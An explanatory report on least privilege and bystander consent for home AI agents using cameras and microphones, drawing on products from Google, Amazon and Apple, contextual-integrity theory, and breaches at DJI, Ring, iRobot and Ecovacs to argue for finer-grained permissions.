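# Least Privilege and Bystander Consent for AI Agents with Home Cameras and Microphones

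## What home agents can sense, and who is in range

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as reading a camera or unlocking a door. By late 2026 such agents run on speakers, wall displays and doorbells in ordinary homes, and in some workplaces. Many depend on ambient sensing, the continuous use of a microphone, camera or other sensor to understand the surroundings without a specific request. The owner, the person who bought or administers the device and controls its settings, has at least clicked through a disclosure screen, but the same sensors also pick up the nanny, the courier and the neighbour, who have not. This raises both the engineering problem of limiting an agent to the access it needs and the question of what a household owes to people who never agreed to be sensed.

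### From sensor to action

When a courier leaves a parcel on a porch, the doorbell camera produces a raw feed, the unprocessed video and audio. Recognition software then reduces the feed to a derived signal, a small output such as the label "person" or "package", or a sentence of description. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, the software captures and describes sound only after motion, a person, an animal, a package or a vehicle triggers a recorded event. It describes only nine kinds of non-verbal sound, including footsteps, breaking glass, screaming or crying, and gunshots.

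The language model then receives the derived signals (sometimes images too), the owner's request, facts stored earlier and a description of the available tools. It outputs either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured command such as "lock, front door" that ordinary software executes. Because the model doesn't operate the lock directly, a program between the model's output and the lock can refuse the command. Finally, the system stores the clip, its description, the conversation and any saved facts. Some of that material becomes input the next time somebody asks a question.

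Older voice assistants had most of these parts, but instead of a language model they had a table that matched phrases to functions, and a request outside the table failed. That was annoying, but it meant an engineer could list everything the assistant would ever do with a given sensor. *Gemini for Home*, Google's announcement of the assistant that replaces Google Assistant, describes a move from rigid commands to ordinary speech. An owner upstairs can mention that they are about to cook and want the lights by the stove, and the kitchen lights come on. Camera alerts that once read "person detected" now describe, for example, a postal driver putting a package on the porch and walking away, and the owner can search days of these descriptions in their own words. Google's sample questions include what time the kids got home and when the dog walker came by.

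Google did not have to build a feature for questions about dog walkers, and this is the most important change for access control. A permission is a recorded grant that lets an agent read certain data or perform certain actions. Permission to use the camera used to cover a short list of functions, but it now covers any question that anyone with an account thinks to ask.

Agents can also combine sensors. Amazon's Omnisense platform uses a 13-megapixel camera, audio, ultrasound, an accelerometer, Wi-Fi radar and measurements of how a room disturbs Wi-Fi signals. It lets Alexa act without being asked, such as by starting a morning routine when it recognises a particular person or warning that the garage door is unlocked after 10 p.m.

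A home agent can also infer new facts from stored ones. Google's *Learn more about Ask Home* gives a harmless-looking example. The owner says that they work from the office on Tuesdays and Thursdays from nine to six, and later asks whether any packages came while they were at work. To answer, the agent must combine the remembered schedule with the camera history. If the owner asked about visitors instead, the same process would produce a list of who came to the house while the owner was out, information that no one in the house ever stated.

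Outside the initial setup, Google's Ask Home saves a fact only when the user requests or confirms it, and a user can ask what it remembers and tell it to forget everything. But the confirmation requirement covers only stated facts. Once an owner turns on camera descriptions, they accumulate without the owner or the person on camera confirming each event.

### What is on sale in late 2026

Amazon's assistant, Alexa+, manages home devices and can also make reservations and buy things. In January Amazon (2026) said Alexa+ had tens of millions of customers, and announced an app store that lets other companies' software use cameras from Ring, its home-security brand. In late October Amazon (2026) reported "hundreds of millions" of users of "the new Alexa experiences", which may be a looser category. The devices it launched that day include a $99.99 Echo Dot speaker with a hub for locks and thermostats,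 and a $249.99 Echo Studio speaker with a camera that lets the owner view the room from a phone. *Amazon puts a camera in Echo Studio so Alexa can see* (Popa, 2026) reports that a button turns off the microphones and camera, and that an indicator shows when video goes to the cloud; the model without a camera stays on sale for $30 less.

Home devices can sense people without using a camera. Amazon's new bedside clock has no camera but tracks breathing by ultrasound if the owner opts in. Recent Echo Show displays use ultrasound, in some cases together with Wi-Fi signals, to detect whether someone is present. By default, this sensing adapts the screen's content, according to Amazon's *Turn Presence Detection Off or On with Your Echo Show 8*.

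Gemini for Home is Google's equivalent, and the old Assistant will be gone permanently in summer 2027 (Schenck, 2026, *Google Home is sorting out issues with speakers, cameras, lights, and more*). Gemini can follow a conversation for up to 15 minutes (Horne, 2026, *Google Home’s latest update tackles one of voice control’s biggest annoyances*). Since June it has also answered spoken questions about live video, such as whether the garbage cans are out front (Droid Life, 2026). Subscribers to the top plan in twenty countries get the written camera descriptions and Home Brief, an evening digest of the day's events. The November update added keyless entry and smarter audio alerts (Alexander, 2026, *From easier entry to smarter savings, here’s what’s new in Google Home*). Premium users will no longer have to configure each camera separately (Schenck, 2026), which is convenient but removes a step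 where an owner might have left one camera out.

Apple entered this market late with HomeView, a 7-inch display for a counter or wall that went on sale on 13 November 2026. Apple designed it to recognise up to six people by face and show each their own messages and calendar, and promises to keep each person's content private from the others. Apple's product page shows a front-door camera, a door lock and a thermostat on one dashboard, and the display can show nine camera feeds, according to Pandey's *Apple HomeView* (2026). TechRadar's *I spent 8 days with an Apple HomeView in my kitchen* found that setup requires an iPhone, so a visitor without one can talk to the display but cannot administer it. Camera search and video summaries are also coming to Apple's Home app in its 2027 software, according to CE Pro's *Apple Intelligence Brings Smarter Cameras, Home App Updates to Apple Ecosystem*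 (2026).

The remaining products move. A robot vacuum with a camera uses it to navigate and avoid cables and shoes, and on many models the owner can watch the camera's live view from a phone. Diaz (2026) reports in *Amazon's 'Ring Robotics' debuts* that on 10 November Ring unveiled a wheeled Rover and a flying Drone Cam, which patrol designated spaces and carry sirens. A guest can avoid a fixed camera by learning where it points and sitting somewhere else, but can't do this with one that patrols.

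### One household

The examples that follow use an invented household. Two adults live in a terraced house with their four-year-old child. Both adults hold administrator accounts, so both are owners. A nanny works there from Monday to Wednesday, 8:30 to 5:30, while the adults are at their offices. Couriers come most days. The neighbour's front path runs alongside theirs, and she sometimes comes in for coffee.

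The house has five connected devices, and one agent can access all of them. The doorbell camera covers the porch, a strip of pavement and the neighbour's path. A display with a camera and microphone stands on the kitchen counter. The vacuum cleans the ground floor at eleven every morning. The smart lock gives each person a separate code, and the thermostat in the hall has a motion sensor.

| Person | Doorbell camera | Kitchen display | Vacuum camera | Smart lock | Thermostat |
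|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two adults | Each exit and return | Meals, arguments, phone calls | Weekends, if at home | Time of each entry | Presence in the hall |
| The child | Each exit and return | Much of the day | Play on the floor, at lens height | No code; enters with an adult | Presence in the hall |
| The nanny | Arrival and departure | Much of a nine-hour shift | Every working day at eleven | Time of each entry, under her own code | Presence while the owners are out |
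| Couriers | Face, uniform, voice, parcel | A voice, if the door is open | Out of range | No code | Out of range |
| The neighbour | Every trip along her own path | Visits | Visits that overlap with cleaning | No code | Visits |

The nanny is in range of all five devices for 27 hours a week. The neighbour's exposure is smaller but more unusual, since most of it happens on her own property. Two of the devices have neither a camera nor a microphone, but one of them, the lock, logs when the nanny's code is used, which is effectively a record of her working hours.

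A bystander is anyone the sensors capture who has no real control over the device. The nanny, the couriers and the neighbour are bystanders, and so is the child, because her parents decide for her. A person can live in the house or use the device and still be a bystander. The nanny may ask the display for timers and songs all day, but she cannot change what it records or read what it has stored. On Google's system, only adult administrators can use the camera features, so she could not see the descriptions of herself. She could press the button that turns off the camera and microphone, but if her employers expect the display to be on, she may have to explain why, and it is doubtful that a switch she has to justify using counts as real control. If only one of the adults in the household held an administrator account, the other would also be a bystander.

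### Least privilege, for watching and keeping as well as acting

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out least privilege as one of eight design principles for computer security in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Least privilege means that a program or person gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. They argued that a program with few privileges does less damage when it fails or when someone misuses it, and that investigators have fewer programs to examine after an incident. They compared the principle to the military rule of "need-to-know".

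Limits on an AI agent's actions matter, but they don't cover most of what is in the table above. People tend to think of these limits first when they apply least privilege to agents. For example, the agent should not open the door to a stranger or spend money without asking. With Amazon's Alexa+ Greetings, a Ring doorbell talks with visitors, works out who they are from what they are wearing, holding or doing, and takes messages. Amazon keeps these conversations separate from the smart-home controls, so a visitor should not be able to unlock anything by talking to the doorbell. This is a sensible use of least privilege for actions, but the visitor's words and image still go into the owner's app, where the owner can review the message next to the video.

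Observing needs its own limit, for a reason that was less pressing in Saltzer and Schroeder's setting. A program that opens a file gets information someone has already put there, while an agent with access to a microphone gets whatever anyone says from then on, including people who have not arrived yet. The owner who grants that access therefore cannot know what information the agent will get. Observing is also harder to undo than unlocking a door. An adult can relock the door, but once the agent has shared the nanny's phone call to her doctor, no setting can make the recipients forget it.

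Storing an observation is a separate privilege from making it. An agent that turns down the heating when nobody is home could use the kitchen camera, but it needs only a yes or no from the thermostat's motion sensor, so least privilege for observing rules out the camera. If the agent stores that yes or no every five minutes, it collects 288 answers a day and 105,120 a year. At one bit each, a year of answers takes up about 13 kilobytes, far less than a typical photograph. Yet the file would show when the family sleeps, which weeks it spends away and roughly when the nanny takes the child out. The heating needs only the latest answer, so keeping the whole series exceeds the agent's privileges even though it was allowed to take each reading.

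### When a flow of information is wrong

Least privilege limits an agent to the data a task requires, but it doesn't determine whether the agent should do the task. If an owner asks what time the nanny arrived on each working day this month, the agent needs a month of doorbell history. An agent that reads only that history has followed the rule, whether or not the owner should get the answer.

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), and at more length in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from, rather than on secrecy. A patient can tell a doctor about an illness without losing privacy, but the doctor would violate that privacy by telling the patient's employer. To judge a flow, Nissenbaum looks at who sends the information, who receives it, whom it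 is about, what type of information it is, and the conditions under which it moves, which she calls the transmission principle.

When a parent opens the door on Monday morning and sees the nanny arrive at 8:40, the recipient and the subject are the same as in the Friday question, and in both cases every individual fact was visible from the street. But on Monday the nanny knows what the parent saw and can mention the late bus. On Friday the sender is a camera and an agent, the information is a dozen arrivals accurate to the minute instead of one that is soon forgotten, and the nanny does not learn that anyone looked. On Nissenbaum's account that is a breach, at least at first sight. If her contract had named the doorbell as the time clock and she could read the same log, the flow would look much more like an ordinary timesheet. Sending the log to the neighbour would still be a breach, regardless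 of the contract.

The method depends on existing norms, and there are hardly any for an agent in a family kitchen. It is also unclear which setting's norms apply. For the parents, the room is home, where they check on their child without asking anyone. For the nanny, it is a workplace, and few employees work under a microphone for nine hours a day. Nissenbaum allows a new information flow to displace an old norm if it serves the setting's purposes better, so the parents can argue from the child's safety. That argument supports, to some extent, an alert that the child and the nanny are back from the park, but it gives very little support for a record of a month of arrival times. A household that works through the five parameters can therefore write a more specific rule than "camera on" or "camera off", such as one that lets the agent report today's safe return to the parents but not compile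 the nanny's hours unless she has agreed to that use and can see the result.

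## How existing devices have exposed people

A rule such as "report the safe return, but don't compile the hours" works only if the company's servers and everyone with a login follow it. In each of the five cases below, some person or system had far more access than the job required. No AI agent misbehaved in these cases, and attacks in which outsiders trick an agent with planted instructions are a newer problem. But an agent works through the same accounts, servers and cameras, so it starts out with whatever excess access they already have.

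### One owner's token and 7,000 vacuums

In early 2026, Sammy Azdoufal wanted to drive his new robot vacuum, a Romo from the Chinese drone maker DJI, with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to work out how DJI's app communicates with the company's servers. He then copied his vacuum's private token, which the servers use to check that he is entitled to its data. When his own program connected with that token, about 7,000 vacuums responded, according to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*.

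Azdoufal repeated this live for the reporter. In nine minutes his laptop catalogued 6,700 devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 of their messages. Including DJI's portable power stations, which use the same servers, he could reach over 10,000 devices. Every three seconds, each vacuum reported its serial number, the rooms it was cleaning and the obstacles it had met. With only the 14-digit serial number of a vacuum owned by the reporter's colleague, Azdoufal could tell that it was cleaning the living room and had 80% of its battery left. Within minutes he also had an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home, which was in another country.

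The evidence about cameras and microphones is a little less direct. Azdoufal said he had been able to look and listen through other people's vacuums and had tested this with a friend. DJI had already cut off that kind of access by the time of the demonstration, so the reporter saw live video only from Azdoufal's own vacuum. DJI conceded that the flaw could have let unauthorised people watch live video, but it remains uncertain whether anyone used it that way.

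The vacuums communicate through MQTT, a messaging system in which devices send messages under named topics to a central server, called a broker, and programs subscribe to the topics they want. According to Azdoufal, DJI's broker checked that a program had a valid token but did not check which topics that token covered. A program could therefore subscribe with a wildcard, which requests every topic at once, and receive the messages of every vacuum on the server. An access list on the broker would have stopped this by limiting each vacuum's token to that vacuum's topics.

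DJI replied that the vacuums had always encrypted their traffic to the server. That encryption prevents eavesdroppers from reading the traffic, but it doesn't stop a subscriber whom the broker has let in. The PIN meant to protect the camera didn't help either, because Azdoufal could open his own vacuum's video without entering it.

DJI told The Verge that it had found the flaw through an internal review in late January and issued a first patch on 8 February. That patch missed some of its servers, so DJI issued a second on 10 February. Between the two patches, a spokesperson sent The Verge a statement that DJI had resolved the issue the week before. About half an hour later, Azdoufal showed the reporter thousands of vacuums still sending him data. By the next morning he could no longer reach any of them, including his own. A company has not fully withdrawn access until the change reaches every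 server, and owners cannot check whether it has.

DJI first said that nearly all the activity it identified came from researchers testing their own devices, "with only a handful of potential exceptions". Its later statement, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, does not mention the exceptions and reports no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. DJI did not explain the exceptions in either statement. The company paid a researcher $30,000 for one finding. Azdoufal shared the email promising him that sum, but DJI did not specify which finding it was for, according to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026). DJI patched the PIN bypass by late February, according to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026).

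The Romo already held several security certificates when this happened. DJI's current privacy page, *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control*, dates three of them to 2025, including one for a European standard that bans default passwords and requires secure software updates. A vacuum can meet both requirements and still send its floor plans to a server that gives them to strangers. DJI has since commissioned a penetration test, in which hired specialists tried to break into a newer model and its app. They found nothing above low risk.

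DJI plans a more fundamental change for its second-generation Romo vacuums, a Local Data Mode that cuts the app's connection to the internet so that photos and video never reach outside servers. Engadget's *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy* (2026) reported in September that the mode would arrive in the last quarter of the year, and DJI's page still lists it as coming soon. If it works as described, a broken permission check on the server would not expose any video. Owners who turn it on would presumably lose the ability to watch the vacuum's camera from the office, a feature some people bought the vacuum for.

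### Staff who could open any customer's videos

DJI's servers failed to enforce a limit on access that DJI intended, whereas Ring, which Amazon bought in February 2018, had no such limit for some time. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Ring in May 2023. According to its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could watch every customer's videos before September 2017. Ring stored the videos unencrypted, and until July 2017 nothing prevented staff from downloading them.

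Some of these people needed some video for their work. A customer-service agent might have to look at one customer's recordings to fix a fault, and an engineer working on floodlight cameras might need outdoor footage. But the agent could also open the videos of thousands of customers who had never called, and the engineer could watch footage from people's bedrooms. Ring had sold more than a million indoor cameras since 2016, and customers often put them in bedrooms and used them as baby monitors.

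The FTC alleged that between June and August 2017 one Ring employee viewed thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women, often for an hour or more a day. He looked for cameras with names like "Master Bedroom" and "Master Bathroom". No software flagged him, but a colleague noticed and told her supervisor, who at first said it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor did not escalate the report until noticing that the man was watching only "pretty girls", and Ring then fired him.

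Ring narrowed access in stages over the next year and a half, and the stages are useful for anyone designing permissions:

- In September 2017 it required customer-service agents to get the customer's consent, but left hundreds of other employees and contractors with access to everything. Four months later a man on the staff used a colleague's email address to find her camera, and watched her stored videos.
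- In February 2018 it limited engineers to videos for which they had a business need. In May an employee gave information about a customer's recordings to her ex-husband.
- In February 2019 it required the customer's consent before most staff could open a private video.

A "business need" rule is better than no rule, but it relies on somebody checking the need, and it can't stop an employee with a legitimate reason to look from telling someone else afterwards. A stricter system would tie each viewing to one customer's open support case, log it, and send an alert when one person opens dozens of unrelated accounts. Such an alert should have caught the 2017 employee within days. Without such a log, nobody knows how many people Ring's staff watched. The FTC alleged that Ring didn't know either, because it learned of the known incidents only when people happened to report them.

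Ring (2023) disputed the FTC's allegations and denied breaking the law. It said it had dealt with the problems on its own, well before the FTC began its inquiry. The complaint partly supports this, because it shows that the main restrictions were in place by early 2019. Ring settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on them.

The terms are in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023). For twenty years, Ring must limit each employee's access to what the job requires, review that access at least once a year, and log each time someone opens a recording, unless that person can see it only in encrypted form. Ring also had to delete recordings from before March 2018 that staff had reviewed and labelled for research, along with faceprints (numerical templates of faces) from the same period.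 Where technically feasible, it had to delete any algorithms developed from those recordings too. The FTC's case over Alexa voice recordings, announced at the same time, was mainly about how long Amazon kept them.

The order also allows people at Ring to watch a recording only for legal reasons, to investigate suspected crime, to prevent harm or financial loss, or with express consent, which Ring cannot obtain through general terms of use. That consent must come from an "authorized user", meaning the account holder or someone the account holder has given access to the account. In the invented household, the parents could therefore let Ring's staff review a clip of the nanny without anyone asking her.

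The compensation also went only to Ring customers. Ring paid $5.8 million, according to the FTC, which sent out more than $5.6 million of it in 2024 in 117,044 payments of about $48 each. The FTC made a second round of payments in August 2025. A visitor whom a Ring employee watched in someone else's bedroom would have received nothing unless she had her own Ring account.

### Test pictures that travelled too far

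Ring staff could view too many people's videos. When pictures from Roomba vacuums leaked, the people looking at them had been hired to do so, and the problem was mostly what the pictures showed.

In December 2022, MIT Technology Review published an investigation into 15 screenshots that workers had posted in private groups on Facebook, Discord and elsewhere. The pictures came from vacuums that iRobot, the maker of Roomba, was testing in people's homes in 2020. One showed a woman on the toilet. Another showed a boy of about eight or nine lying on a hallway floor, looking at the camera.

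iRobot needed pictures of real rooms to teach its software to recognise furniture, cables and other obstacles. Software of this kind learns from examples that people have labelled by hand, so iRobot sent images to Scale AI, a company that distributes labelling work to contractors around the world. Contractors in Venezuela, who were drawing boxes around the objects in each picture, shared some of the images with one another online. The 15 screenshots were a tiny sample. iRobot had shared more than two million images with Scale AI, and others with other labelling companies.

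The contractors could have labelled the furniture without seeing the people near it if the vacuum or iRobot's software had detected people and blacked them out before any picture left the company. Detection software sometimes misses people, particularly when the camera is a few inches above the floor, so a second control, such as a labelling system that blocks downloads, would also have been sensible. No system can stop a worker from photographing the screen with a phone. But the damage a leak can do depends mainly on what the company collected and passed on.

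iRobot confirmed that the images were genuine. It emphasised that they came from modified development vacuums rather than anything sold in shops, and that the testers were employees or paid volunteers who had agreed in writing to send video to the company. It said that sharing the images had broken confidentiality agreements, that it was ending its relationship with the labelling provider responsible, and that it was taking steps to prevent another leak. So the change that followed was mostly a change of supplier. In a follow-up report in January 2023, several testers told the magazine that they felt misled, partly because they had not understood that people would look at the pictures.

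Even if the testers had understood perfectly, the boy on the floor would not have agreed to anything. iRobot put a bright green sticker on the test vacuums to show that they were recording, and left it to the testers to remove anything sensitive from the vacuum's path, "including children". This made the people paid to collect the data responsible for protecting bystanders, in homes where a child may walk into a hallway at any moment. In the invented household, the nanny would have to follow an instruction like that three days a week.

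### Strangers speaking through the vacuum

In May 2024, intruders took control of Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in several American cities. Australia's ABC interviewed a Minnesota lawyer whose vacuum began making sounds like a broken-up radio signal. He opened the app and saw that a stranger was using the vacuum's camera and remote control. He changed the password and restarted the vacuum, but it soon moved again, and a voice shouted racist slurs through its speaker in front of his family. The same day, a hijacked vacuum in Los Angeles chased its owner's dog. A few days later, one in El Paso shouted slurs at its owner until he unplugged it. Ecovacs did not disclose how many customers were affected, so the total may be higher.

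Ecovacs told the ABC that it had found no breach of its own systems and attributed the takeovers to credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries usernames and passwords leaked from one website on another. This works on anyone who has reused a password. The vacuum also required a four-digit PIN to open the camera, but two security researchers had shown publicly in December 2023 that only the app checked the PIN. Ecovacs's servers and the vacuum did not, so an intruder could get around the PIN by bypassing the app. Ecovacs said that it had since fixed this, although one of the researchers thought the fix inadequate. The company promised X2 owners a further security update in November 2024.

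Ring gives a much better idea than the Ecovacs cases of how common such attacks can be. In the same complaint, the FTC alleged that intruders used credential stuffing and automated password guessing to compromise the accounts of about 55,000 American customers between January 2019 and March 2020. In at least 910 accounts they went further, for example by watching live or stored video, affecting about 1,250 cameras. Around 500 of these were indoor models, which were a fairly small part of Ring's range, so the intruders seem to have been looking for them. In at least 20 cases they kept their access for more than a month. Some threatened people through the speakers, and one child became so afraid of her bedroom that she needed therapy.

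Known, inexpensive controls would have prevented most of this. According to an internal document, Ring had allowed thousands of login attempts per second from a single internet address. The document's author thought half a dozen a day would be appropriate. Ring also accepted passwords as weak as "abcd1234". In May 2019 it began offering two-factor authentication, which requires something besides the password, such as a code sent to a phone. But Ring did little to encourage customers to use it, and fewer than 2% turned it on that year.

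That last figure is the strongest argument against leaving security to the owner's choice. An owner who doesn't turn on two-factor authentication also puts everyone else in the room at risk, and none of them can turn it on. Yet the court's order requires Ring only to offer it to customers, while staff who can access stored videos must use it or something equally strong.

South Korean government agencies that tested camera vacuums reported in 2025 that a flaw in Dreame's X50 Ultra could let hackers watch its camera in real time, and that hackers could steal photos from an Ecovacs model and a Narwal model, according to The Verge. Vacuums from Samsung and LG did well in the same tests, which suggests that camera vacuums can avoid these failures.

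### People who already have the password

Strangers or employees did the damage in the cases so far, but a partner, relative or flatmate can also misuse a device. They don't need to steal a password if the household shares one, and they may be able to pick up the device and use it without one.

The best evidence on how often this goes wrong comes from two online surveys of American adults, published in 2023. In late 2021, researchers asked 100 people open-ended questions about smart-home devices and sorted the incidents they described into ten categories, such as monitoring someone's activities, changing settings and making a purchase. In July 2022, they asked a second group of 483 people, demographically matched to the US population, whether each type of incident had happened to one of their own devices in the past five years, whether they had done it to someone else's, and what permission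 there had been. The researchers then picked one incident per person and asked about it in detail.

The paper reports that 43% of participants had experienced unauthorised use of their own devices. (It also gives the number as 224, which would be 46% of 483, so one of the two figures seems to be slightly off.) Unauthorised use was defined broadly as any use without explicit permission, including by a friend who assumed that it was fine to put on a film. The most common kind of incident was someone using a device for entertainment, and the most common device was a smart TV.

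At least 19% of participants had experienced misuse, which the researchers defined as unauthorised use that left the owner uncomfortable or upset. The true share could be higher, because the follow-up questions covered only one incident per person and could have missed misuse in others. Most of those responsible were family, friends or flatmates. One participant's partner got the login for a Ring doorbell and watched the participant come and go, then revealed this by speaking through the device. In the researchers' model of what made people uncomfortable, monitoring had the largest effect by a wide margin, raising the odds of greater discomfort about 58-fold compared with borrowing a device for entertainment. The exact number is uncertain because the sample contained few incidents with cameras.

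These surveys probably miss some of the worst cases, for two reasons. The researchers did not seek out households with an abusive partner, where the same devices can do much more harm. They also asked only about misuse against the owner's wishes, so the results leave out owners who use a device to spy on somebody else. If one of the parents in the invented household spent the afternoon watching the nanny through the kitchen display, the surveys would count neither unauthorised use nor misuse, since the parent is authorised to use the display and comfortable with that use. The 19% is therefore evidence about conflicts over control of a device, and it does not show how often bystanders are watched.

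No single company was held responsible for these incidents, and no settlement followed. There is also no obvious technical fix. Separate logins, an alert whenever a new phone signs in, and an easy way to remove that phone would help with the doorbell case. But earlier research found that people who trust their housemates sometimes choose not to set up access controls, and it would be odd to expect a couple to configure them in case the relationship goes wrong. Controls against household misuse therefore probably have to work by default. For example, a camera could signal to everyone in the room when someone is watching remotely, and no single administrator could turn the signal off. Even then, the nanny would know that a parent was watching but would have no say in it.

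An agent makes this last kind of excess worse. The partner with the doorbell login had to sit and watch the video, but searchable descriptions of it make that unnecessary.

The table pairs each failure with the type of excess that contributed most to it, although several failures involved more than one type. For example, the Roomba pictures also reached too many people.

| Failure | Type of excess | Known scale | Control that would have helped most |
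|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo flaw, 2026 | Too many devices per credential | About 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries | A server check that ties each token to its own device |
| Ring staff access, mainly before 2019 | Too many staff | All customers' videos; at least 81 women in one episode | Access by job and support case, with a log of every viewing |
| Roomba test images, reported 2022 | Too much collected | 15 leaked images, from more than two million sent for labelling | Removing people from images before labellers see them |
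| Ecovacs takeovers, 2024, and Ring account attacks, 2019–20 | Too little authentication | Several Ecovacs owners; about 55,000 Ring customers | Compulsory two-factor login, limits on login attempts, and a PIN that the server checks |
| Misuse within households, surveyed 2021–22 | Too much power for one household member | At least 19% of 483 US adults | Separate logins, sign-in alerts, and a visible sign of remote viewing |

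## Granting access by device, room, person and purpose

Owners can't repair a vacuum maker's servers, but before their own agent runs, they can decide what it may access. Many apps have one switch per device, so the agent gets either full access to the doorbell or none. That is too coarse for the invented household, where the parents want to know when a parcel arrives. The agent can tell them that without watching the neighbour walk to her car.

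### The parts of a permission

A permission precise enough to settle real cases has seven parts:

- **Requester:** the agent acting alone, the agent acting for a particular person, or a person using the device directly.
- **Device:** the doorbell, say, rather than "cameras".
- **Data or action:** one reading or one command.
- **Room:** the space the sensor covers at that moment.
- **Hours:** a schedule, or a condition such as "when nobody is home".
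- **Purpose:** the task that justifies the access.
- **Expiry:** the date or event that ends it.

For example, the agent may, for one year, read the labels "person" and "package" from the doorbell camera on the porch at any hour to announce deliveries.

Access should depend on who is asking, because one agent serves several people. If the agent always works with the parents' access, anyone who speaks to the kitchen display has that access. A safer rule limits each request to what both the agent and the speaker are allowed to access, and treats an unrecognised voice as a guest. Access should also depend on the room, because devices move. A grant for "the display" still applies if someone carries it to a bedroom, so the grant should be for "the display in the kitchen" and lapse when the display leaves that room.

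Purpose is the hardest part to enforce because software can't check why a parent wants to know something. But it can limit the form of the answer. For example, allowing only "one alert today, to the parents' phones, with no history" achieves most of what an unenforceable rule like "for the child's safety" is meant to do.

The data-or-action part has to separate observing from acting, and often has to make finer distinctions. On a smart lock, reading whether the door is locked, locking it, unlocking it, reading the entry log and adding a code are five different privileges. A doorbell can supply a ring, a label, a written description, a still picture or video, but a delivery alert needs only the label. Derived signals aren't always harmless. The label "Person at door" reveals little, but a written description could record that the nanny arrived in tears.

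Device makers are starting to standardise derived signals. Version 1.6 of Matter, a shared standard that lets devices from different companies work together, includes a provisional "ambient context sensor". Montenegro, Son and colleagues write in *CSA Matter 1.6 Release* that the sensor can report 10 human activities, 12 kinds of object and 21 sounds, partly so that a home agent can combine them. For example, an agent can learn more from an adult, a fall and a shattering noise in the bathroom than from a fall alone. Giving the agent these labels is much better than giving it a bathroom camera. But the labels also include sleeping and coughing, and a household worried about falls needs only a few of the 43, so a grant covering the whole sensor would still be coarse.

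### What happened when access followed the device

The clearest measurement of coarse grants comes from *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, 2016), which examined SmartThings, a Samsung-owned platform where outside developers published apps for locks, lights and alarms. The researchers could not access the company servers that ran the apps, so they downloaded the source code of 499 of the 521 apps in the store and built a tool that compared the commands and readings each app used with those the platform gave it.

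At least 276 apps (55%) requested a bundle of functions and used only part of it. One app locked the door automatically and never unlocked it, but SmartThings granted the lock and unlock commands together, so the app could do both. Another 213 apps (43%) received whole bundles that they had not requested. Once an owner selected a lock for an app that only monitored batteries, that app could also open the lock and set new codes. Developers could not prevent this, because the platform attached apps to whole devices.

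The researchers built such a battery monitor to see how much harm it could do. Whenever a user programmed a new door code, the lock's software sent the code in plain text to every app connected to the lock, and the monitor forwarded it by text message. They then described a battery monitor to 22 SmartThings users without mentioning security. Seventeen were interested in installing it and 20 would have connected it to the door lock, but only three realised that it could send out their door codes. This was a small group of enthusiasts, and more than half had over six years of professional programming experience. Since most of them didn't work out what they were granting, the household's parents are unlikely to.

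Excess access is also hard to remove. By the time of the study, 68 apps relied on functions they had never requested, apparently mostly for harmless extras. One app that woke people by slowly brightening the lights also changed the lights' colour, so removing the excess access would have broken it.

The researchers told SmartThings about their findings in December 2015. The company replied in April 2016 that a team reviewed apps by hand and that it intended to limit access to what each action needed. SecurityWeek reported that the company publicly said it had taken steps but played down the risk. SmartThings ended support for the old apps on 31 December 2022, when it moved to a new system that it promoted as faster and more reliable.

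Today's grants are better but still coarse. SmartThings' *API Access App Setup* lists separate permissions for reading a device, editing it and sending it commands, and a grant can be limited to a single device. A battery monitor with only read access can't open the door. But there are no permissions for individual commands, so an app allowed to lock the door can presumably also unlock it.

SmartThings has also shortened the life of personal access tokens, which let a user's own software into their account. They now last 24 hours, whereas those made before 30 December 2024 could last up to 50 years, according to SmartThings' *Authorization and Permissions*. But Home Assistant, free software for running a smart home on one's own hardware, needs such a token only once, to create its own SmartThings app on the user's account. Home Assistant instructs the user to select every permission in the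 "Applications" group. The app remains after the token expires, so an owner who checks only the token's expiry date will miss the app's continuing access.

### How people want access to vary

Finer permissions are worth building only if people want the distinctions they allow. *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (He, Golla and colleagues, 2018) reports an online survey of 425 American adults. Each participant considered one of 22 capabilities, such as watching live video or deleting a lock's log. They decided whether a spouse, a 16-year-old, an 8-year-old, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour should have it always, sometimes or never. They also judged whether eight circumstances, including time of day and the person's age, should affect that decision.

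People were much more willing to allow some functions of a device than others. Averaged over the six relationships, 32.5% would never let the person play music through a voice assistant, but 59.7% would never let them order things through it. For locks, about a quarter would never let the person answer the door (excluding the 8-year-old), while 76.8% would never let them delete the log, and some withheld this even from a spouse.

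Relationships mattered at least as much. On average across capabilities, 93.5% of participants would always give a spouse access, compared with 18.1% for a visiting relative, 10.3% for a babysitter and 0.7% for a neighbour. Live video was an exception, since 57.1% would never let a visiting relative watch it but only 33.3% would never let a babysitter. He and colleagues attribute this to the babysitter's job, and two-thirds of participants said she should sometimes be able to answer the doorbell. This is fairly good support for including purpose in a permission, because people gave more access to someone they trusted less when her work required it.

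Some circumstances mattered to most people. An average of 78% considered age relevant, and 81% of those asked about live video cared where the camera was. No single rule would suit everyone for other circumstances. About 44% thought it mattered who else was nearby, but some of them would allow more access when they were home to supervise, while others would allow less because the visitor could ask them instead.

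These percentages are rough because only about 19 of the 425 participants judged each of the 22 capabilities. The gap between the relative and the babysitter on live video is roughly five people, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two relationships overall. The situations were also hypothetical, and every participant answered as the person in charge of the home, so babysitters were not asked what the parents should be able to see.

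### What current platforms can express

Two rules the invented household might want, "doorbell events but not video" and "only when the nanny is away", are a useful test of real products.

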